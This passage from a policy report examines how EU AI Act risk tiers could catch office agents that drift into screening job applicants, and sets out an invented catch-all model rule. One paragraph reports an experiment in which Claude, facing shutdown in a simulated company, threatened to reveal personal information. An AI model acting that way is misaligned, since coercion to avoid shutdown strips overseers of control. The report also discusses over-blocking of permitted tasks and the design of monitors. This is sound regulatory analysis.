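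Other gaps come from the way agents work. An office agent can start screening applicants months after its provider classified it correctly, and nobody is obliged to check whether its use has changed. Evidence of the change may exist only in one customer's logs and stored notes. Incident rules and standards designed for more predictable systems may not cover what the agent has done. Extra staff could help authorities find such agents, but in case C they might still find that no person or company has a high-risk duty the authorities can enforce.

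## Would a catch-all rule work for AI agents?

Under a catch-all export rule, a pump maker can come under a new duty just by learning what a customer wants the pumps for. A similar rule for agents would require anyone who learns that an agent has started screening job applicants to act, even if nobody had decided to use the agent for that.

Parts of this idea have already been published. CSET argues that existing US catch-all controls can apply to AI models that help someone build weapons. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) proposes procedures for moving an AI system between tiers of regulation after its release. But nobody appears to have proposed a catch-all for ordinary high-risk uses such as hiring. The argument below, the model rule and most of the comparison with exports are original to this report, and no authority or company has tested them.

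### The argument and its premises

The case for a catch-all has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No list of uses can cover a general-purpose agent.
2. Export law had the same problem with dual-use goods and responded with a catch-all.
3. The conditions that make a catch-all work also exist with agents.
4. AI law should therefore add a catch-all.

The claim about lists can mean that Annex III omits some dangerous uses. That is probably true, but the EU can correct omissions. The European Commission notes that the Act provides for a yearly review of the list. The claim can also mean that nobody can tell, when a company sells an agent, which of the listed uses the agent will take on. Cases A, B and C involve this second problem, because recruitment has been in Annex III all along.

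*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes the same difficulty for AI in general. People repurpose and recombine systems, so a model that is low-risk by itself may produce high-risk results as part of a larger decision process. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an agent's risks often grow when it gets new tools or enters a new setting, while the legal duties that apply to it stay the same.

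An export catch-all solves only the problem of classifying items in advance. It covers any item, but only for a short, closed list of forbidden end uses, such as missiles and chemical weapons. A catch-all for agents would work the same way if it covered any agent but only the uses in Annex III, so it would not address a dangerous use that Annex III omits. The premise should therefore be that classifying a general-purpose agent at the time of sale cannot settle which listed uses it will perform. This narrower claim is easier to defend and is enough for the argument.

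In this form, the argument also fits the main defence of use-based rules. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out that one model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help to decide who gets a loan. These uses have different risks, and the model's technical properties reveal little about any of them. They conclude that the law should generally target what AI is used for and what results from it. A catch-all would still regulate by use and would change only when the law determines that use.

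The premise about export law is historically correct, as Iraq's purchases in the 1980s showed. But it is weaker evidence that catch-alls work, because BIS publishes no estimate of how much diversion its controls prevent, and the best data on smuggling concern AI chips, which are on a control list. CSET suggests that controlling what US persons support could be an option where the government can't define clear technical thresholds for AI systems. That is a good reason to consider controls based on use, but it doesn't show that they would be effective.

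To assess the third premise, we need to know what a catch-all rule depends on. Someone who can withhold the item has to learn about the forbidden use in time to do so. Forbidden uses have to be recognisable, and an authority has to be able to decide doubtful cases.

### Exports and agents compared

An article in Just Security makes part of this comparison. It describes export rules as designed for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", whereas an AI model can produce unlimited outputs for users who may be anonymous. The other comparisons are original to this report.

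| | Exports | AI agents | Where a catch-all fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | One delivery | Continuing service | Agents |
| What the supplier sees afterwards | Usually nothing | Possibly every action | Agents, if the provider hosts them |
| Origin of the use | A person's intent | A person's goal and the agent's own choice of means | Exports |
| Who decides | A state licensing office | Mostly the provider itself | Exports |
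| Uses covered | A few grave ones | Many ordinary ones | Exports |
| Volume | Thousands of licence applications a year | Possibly millions of tasks a day | Exports |

A pump maker that learns a week after delivery that its pumps went to a missile plant can't get them back. A company that hosts an agent can withdraw a function at any time, so even late knowledge is useful. But the host also has to respond to warning signs for as long as the customer uses the agent, while the pump maker can mostly stop worrying about an order once it has shipped.

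The host can also see much more than an exporter, but it may not understand what it sees. Its records might show that the agent opened 40 documents and sent six invitations. The firm knows that it has a vacancy and that no member of staff has chosen whom to interview. Each has part of the evidence, which is a reason to give both duties. If the agent runs on the firm's own computers, the agent's provider is in much the same position as the pump maker.

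Export catch-alls assume that someone wants the forbidden result, but an agent can do things that nobody wants. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in a simulated company and gave it a broad goal, such as promoting US industrial competitiveness. Claude read in the company's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the plan. If asked for an end-user statement, the managers could truthfully have written "industrial competitiveness" as the intended use. A rule for agents therefore has to depend on what the agent does as well as on what its user wants, and export law offers little guidance on how to write such a rule.

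BIS decides whether a doubtful export can go ahead, but under the AI Act the provider would normally reclassify its own agent, and it has an interest in finding the agent harmless. In an open letter that Uuk reports, three civil society groups raise a similar concern about developers of advanced models and want the EU to be able to verify what these companies declare. State licensing would reduce this conflict of interest, but a firm that had to wait as long for a licence as exporters do could lose its best applicants.

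The design of a rule depends most on the uses it covers. The US government wants to stop almost any export that would help a hostile missile programme, so refusing a licence is a sensible default. Ranking job applicants is legal and often useful, and the AI Act aims to make companies do it with tests, logs and human oversight. A catch-all for agents should therefore lead to compliance more often than to a ban. The uses it would cover are also harder to recognise. Most engineers can recognise a missile, but the Commission needs pages of examples to distinguish filtering job applications from arranging them.

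There are too many tasks to license each one. Suppose again that a provider's agents carry out 1,000 high-risk tasks a day. That makes 365,000 a year, about 12 times the number of licence applications BIS handled in 2025. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for the national AI authority. Even if those officials handled only this provider's cases, each would have to decide about 17 every working day. A workable rule would apply to a function instead of a task. Once the provider and a customer had established that the customer's agent ranks applicants, that finding would cover every later ranking.

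So only some agents meet the conditions for a catch-all. An agent is most likely to meet them when a company hosts it and a person can recognise its new use from what it does.

### A model rule

The following rule is an invented illustration, not a published proposal:

1. *Triggers.* This rule applies to the provider or deployer of an AI agent outside the high-risk tier if
   - an authority notifies it that the agent is or may be performing a use listed in Annex III,
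   - it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the agent is doing so, or
   - it has noticed a red flag of such a use and hasn't resolved it within two working days.
2. *Pause.* It must pause that function for the customer concerned, keep the relevant records and inform the other party. The agent's other functions may continue.
3. *Reclassification.* It must reclassify the agent for that use. The function may resume once the provider or deployer has recorded good reasons why the use isn't high-risk, or once one of them has met the high-risk requirements.
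4. *Avoidance.* Deliberately avoiding knowledge counts as knowledge.

The notice and the "high probability" standard come from export law. The red-flag trigger is stricter than its US model, which treats an unresolved red flag only as evidence of knowledge. Here, an unresolved flag is enough by itself to trigger the rule. This seems fair because the immediate consequence is a pause rather than a penalty.

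The rule would mainly force a decision. At present, the firm in case C may never have to choose whether to keep the screening. Under the rule, it would have to pause, then either give up the function or adopt it openly. Article 25 already covers a firm that adopts a new purpose, so the model rule would need few new duties beyond the duty to stop and choose.

A rule can easily require a firm to pause a function, but doing so is harder because an office agent has no separate ranking tool to switch off. The firm might have to keep applications away from the agent or delete its notes about senders, and either step could also prevent the agent from doing harmless work.

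*Beyond Tools and Persons* contains the published proposal most similar to this rule. It classifies AI systems partly by their social role, and gives the example of a cleaning robot that becomes an elderly person's main companion without any technical change. It proposes reassessing a system after a major software update, after a set period of use (for example, 12 months), or when users or others report a significant change in how people relate to it. A system could move to a higher or lower tier. The paper also proposes "transition protocols" that would include notices to manufacturers and deployers, new duties and a grace period. The fixed period has an advantage over the model rule because it doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. But 12 months would be too long for case C, in which most of the change happens between March and June.

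As a more technical alternative, Nannini and colleagues recommend versioned snapshots of an agent's memory and tools. They argue that nobody can measure a substantial modification unless the provider first defines the boundaries of this runtime state. A change to that state would then trigger a review, whether or not anyone knew what the agent was now doing. It would be difficult to choose which changes matter, since an office agent may add harmless notes to its memory every day.

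One duty in the AI Act already covers changes during use. Uuk explains that, from December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them, and update the assessment if relevant elements change. But this duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so it doesn't cover an office agent that has gradually taken on hiring tasks.

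### Cases A, B and C under the rule

In case A, the manager who asks for the ranking knows about it. The firm would know too if the rule treated an employee's knowledge as the firm's, as BIS often does. The firm would have no time to pause the agent first, but it would have to set the ranking aside before choosing whom to interview. This requirement is milder than the broad reading of Article 25, which would effectively ban the request. If the manager made the same change through several small requests, the instruction to draft refusals to the bottom 30 applicants would be a red flag, because it depends on a selection.

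The agent's provider probably wouldn't know about case A, even if its logs contained the request, but the rule would still work because the firm has its own duty.

In case B, nobody asks for a ranking, but the manager can see its result. The calendar shows interviews with six of the 40 applicants, and no person chose those six. That is a red flag, which the manager could resolve by asking the agent how it made the selection. The rule would probably catch this case, but only after the agent had sent the invitations. The two working days for resolving the red flag might also end after the Friday deadline. To prevent the selection from taking effect, the firm would need a control that stopped the agent before it contacted anyone.

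Case C is much harder, because the manager doesn't see the applications on the second page and so has little reason to look for them. Someone in HR might notice that the interviewees keep coming from the same two or three employers. But the manager already favoured those employers before the agent started ranking the mail, so the pattern would have an innocent explanation. Suppose there is a 2% chance each week that somebody notices the pattern and connects it with the agent. After six months, the chance that anyone has done so is only about 41%.

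The model rule would therefore miss much of the harm in case C. The rule would help if an applicant complained, because an authority could then notify the firm that its agent may be screening applicants, without having to prove it first. That notice would create the duty missing from the present Act. But the applicant would still have to suspect that software was involved.

### The Commission's presumption and the model rule

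The Commission's draft guidelines presume that an agent advertised for general use has high-risk purposes unless its provider consistently excludes them. This presumption depends on what the provider says at the time of sale, whereas the model rule depends on what someone later learns about the agent's use.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers and ten of them use its office agent for hiring. Under the presumption, the agent is high-risk for all 1,000 if the provider advertises it for any office task, and for none if the provider rewrites its materials to exclude hiring. The model rule could apply to just those ten, but only if they or the provider knew what the agents were doing.

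The presumption is much easier to enforce than the model rule. An authority can read a website and a manual without access to anyone's mailbox, and it can act before an agent ranks any applicants. The model rule needs evidence from inside a firm, and by the time an authority gets it, some applicants may have lost their chance at a job.

The two could work together. Under the model rule, a provider that had excluded hiring would have to act once it learned that a customer was ignoring the exclusion. The provider would then have to take the exclusion seriously after the sale, and not just use it to stay out of the high-risk tier.

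### Capability and company size

Other laws avoid the problem of changing uses by regulating something more stable, such as a model's capability. A duty based on capability applies before anyone has chosen a use, which is valuable if the harm could be catastrophic, because penalties afterwards may come too late. An authority can also check a threshold such as training compute fairly easily.

Wang and colleagues think such technical thresholds should be a last resort. A compute threshold can miss a small model that spreads misinformation and include a large one that models the climate. It can also encourage companies to change their technology instead of reducing the risk. Their example is EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky.

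They would accept a technology-specific rule if technology-neutral rules were clearly impractical, if the risk were severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweighed the harm. A rule against helping people make biological weapons might meet these conditions. A rule for hiring probably wouldn't, because a law can address unfair selection whatever software the employer uses.

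A model's capability is also a poor measure of how much an agent can do. *Mind The Gap* points out that a very advanced model that only writes text cannot act by itself, while an older, smaller one can do a lot if it runs in a loop with permission to change a database. Duties based on capability suit dangers that come from the model, like the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, but not case C, where the danger comes from notes about one manager's habits.

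A law can also attach duties to companies. Gardhouse and colleagues cite California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which base their heavier duties on characteristics of the developer. These duties still apply when an agent's function changes, so nobody has to reclassify the agent. Wang and colleagues note that a small number of developers supply much of the market, which gives them great influence over everyone who builds on their models. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that laws aimed at large developers may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies. Such laws also give the firm in case C no reason to examine its inbox.

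### Permissions for particular actions

Several authors would regulate what an agent is allowed to do. Gardhouse and colleagues want governance to pay more attention to an agent's tools, permissions and interfaces. *Mind The Gap* goes further, arguing that an agent's purpose can't become too broad on its own because its instructions and tools strictly limit it. On this view, the law should target developers' decisions about access.

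Researchers have also proposed ways to make permissions depend on risk. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk, describes two. Marín and Chaudhary would estimate an upper limit on unobserved risk and allow an action only if there is a safety margin above that limit. Pan and Hou would review an agent's work more intensively when the task is riskier. Both methods depend on good estimates of risk.

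Permissions are better than a catch-all where the firm can block an action before any damage occurs, as with the invitations in case B. But *Mind The Gap* overstates how tightly tools limit a purpose. An agent allowed only to read and reorder mail can sort messages by urgency or move job applications to the bottom. In case C, the firm has already permitted every action.

### Liability after harm

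Under a liability rule, a court would examine what an agent did and whom it harmed, without needing to know its risk tier. In case C, the court might hold the company that designed the agent's memory responsible, which Article 25 doesn't do. The prospect of paying damages would also encourage companies to prevent harms that legislators hadn't thought of.

However, claimants would face serious obstacles. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue, so they would have to rely on other laws. Wang and colleagues explain that liability usually requires foreseeable harm, and that courts tend not to blame the makers of general tools for what customers do with them. Telephone makers, for example, aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Responsibility can also be hard to divide once a customer has adapted a model, because it's no longer clear which company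 made which part of the finished product.

The applicant in case C would first have to find out about the agent, and even then she might struggle to prove that she would otherwise have got the job. A catch-all could help a little, because the records a firm kept during a pause might serve as evidence.

### Rules on hiring itself

Wang and colleagues also recommend examining the whole "risk chain", the steps that lead to a harm, and strengthening barriers outside the AI system. Their main example is biological weapons. An AI model might help someone with the science, but they would still need dangerous materials and a laboratory, and governments can control access to both.

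They don't apply this method to office work, but it suggests another answer to case C. The law could require employers to have a named person record a decision on every job application. The applications on the second page would then show up as undecided, and the firm would discover the screening even if nobody suspected the agent. The rule wouldn't depend on how the agent worked, who hosted it or what its provider had promised.

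It would also burden employers that use no AI, and a busy manager might record 40 decisions without reading the applications. It would cover only hiring, so other uses, such as lending, would need their own rules. Still, it would probably expose case C sooner than the model rule, because the missing decisions would be visible without anyone looking for a fault in the software.

### Wilful blindness, over-blocking and privacy

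A rule based on knowledge can reward companies for not knowing. The model rule counts deliberate avoidance as knowledge, but it still shares this weakness with the US standard, because a provider with no monitor may face less legal risk than one that receives alerts. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* warns more generally that companies learn to design their products around legal categories. Some might therefore design agents that never show anyone a warning sign.

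Two additions would reduce this incentive. The law could require hosts to carry out a minimum check, such as a quarterly test of how agents treat job applications at a sample of consenting firms. If a host runs a reasonable monitor and acts on its alerts, the law could also shield it from penalties for what the monitor misses. Just Security similarly recommends incentives for AI developers to build strong internal controls on exports. But a duty to check would mean that the rule no longer depends only on knowledge. It would extend part of the Act's monitoring duty to agents outside the high-risk tier, and providers could reasonably object to the cost.

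The opposite danger is that hosts block too much. Just Security warns that AI companies can't block every subject that export law covers without crippling their models. Similarly, a host under the model rule might refuse any task that mentions a job application. An agent then couldn't book interviews, check an advertisement for discriminatory wording or help an applicant improve a CV, even though none of these tasks needs high-risk treatment when a separate tool does it.

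The model rule limits this danger by pausing one function for one customer, and by letting it resume if there is a good explanation. Lawmakers could also penalize only companies that ignore a red flag, not those that investigate and reach a reasonable but wrong conclusion. Some over-blocking would probably remain, because refusing a task takes less work than investigating it. Over-blocking could also be counterproductive. If the firm's agent refuses to rank applicants, the manager might paste their CVs into a chatbot on a private account, where the firm can't see what happens.

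The privacy objection is harder to answer, because a host can learn how customers use an agent only by examining their work. A shipment leaves records with carriers and customs offices, but Just Security notes that a prompt to a public model leaves little evidence that outsiders can find. The host's logs may be the only record, which creates pressure to keep and search them.

One response is to give the main duty to investigate to the firm that uses the agent, since it already holds the mail and the job applications. The provider would have to act on information it already receives, such as through sales calls and support requests, and on alerts from any monitor the firm had accepted. The provider could forward an alert to the firm without having its own staff read the messages, so a law firm or hospital could keep its files confidential.

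This arrangement would help a dishonest firm hide what its agent was doing. That may be acceptable for hiring, since the alternative is to let providers search the correspondence of thousands of honest customers. It would be much harder to accept if the agent were helping someone build a weapon, and in that case the provider may already have duties under export law.
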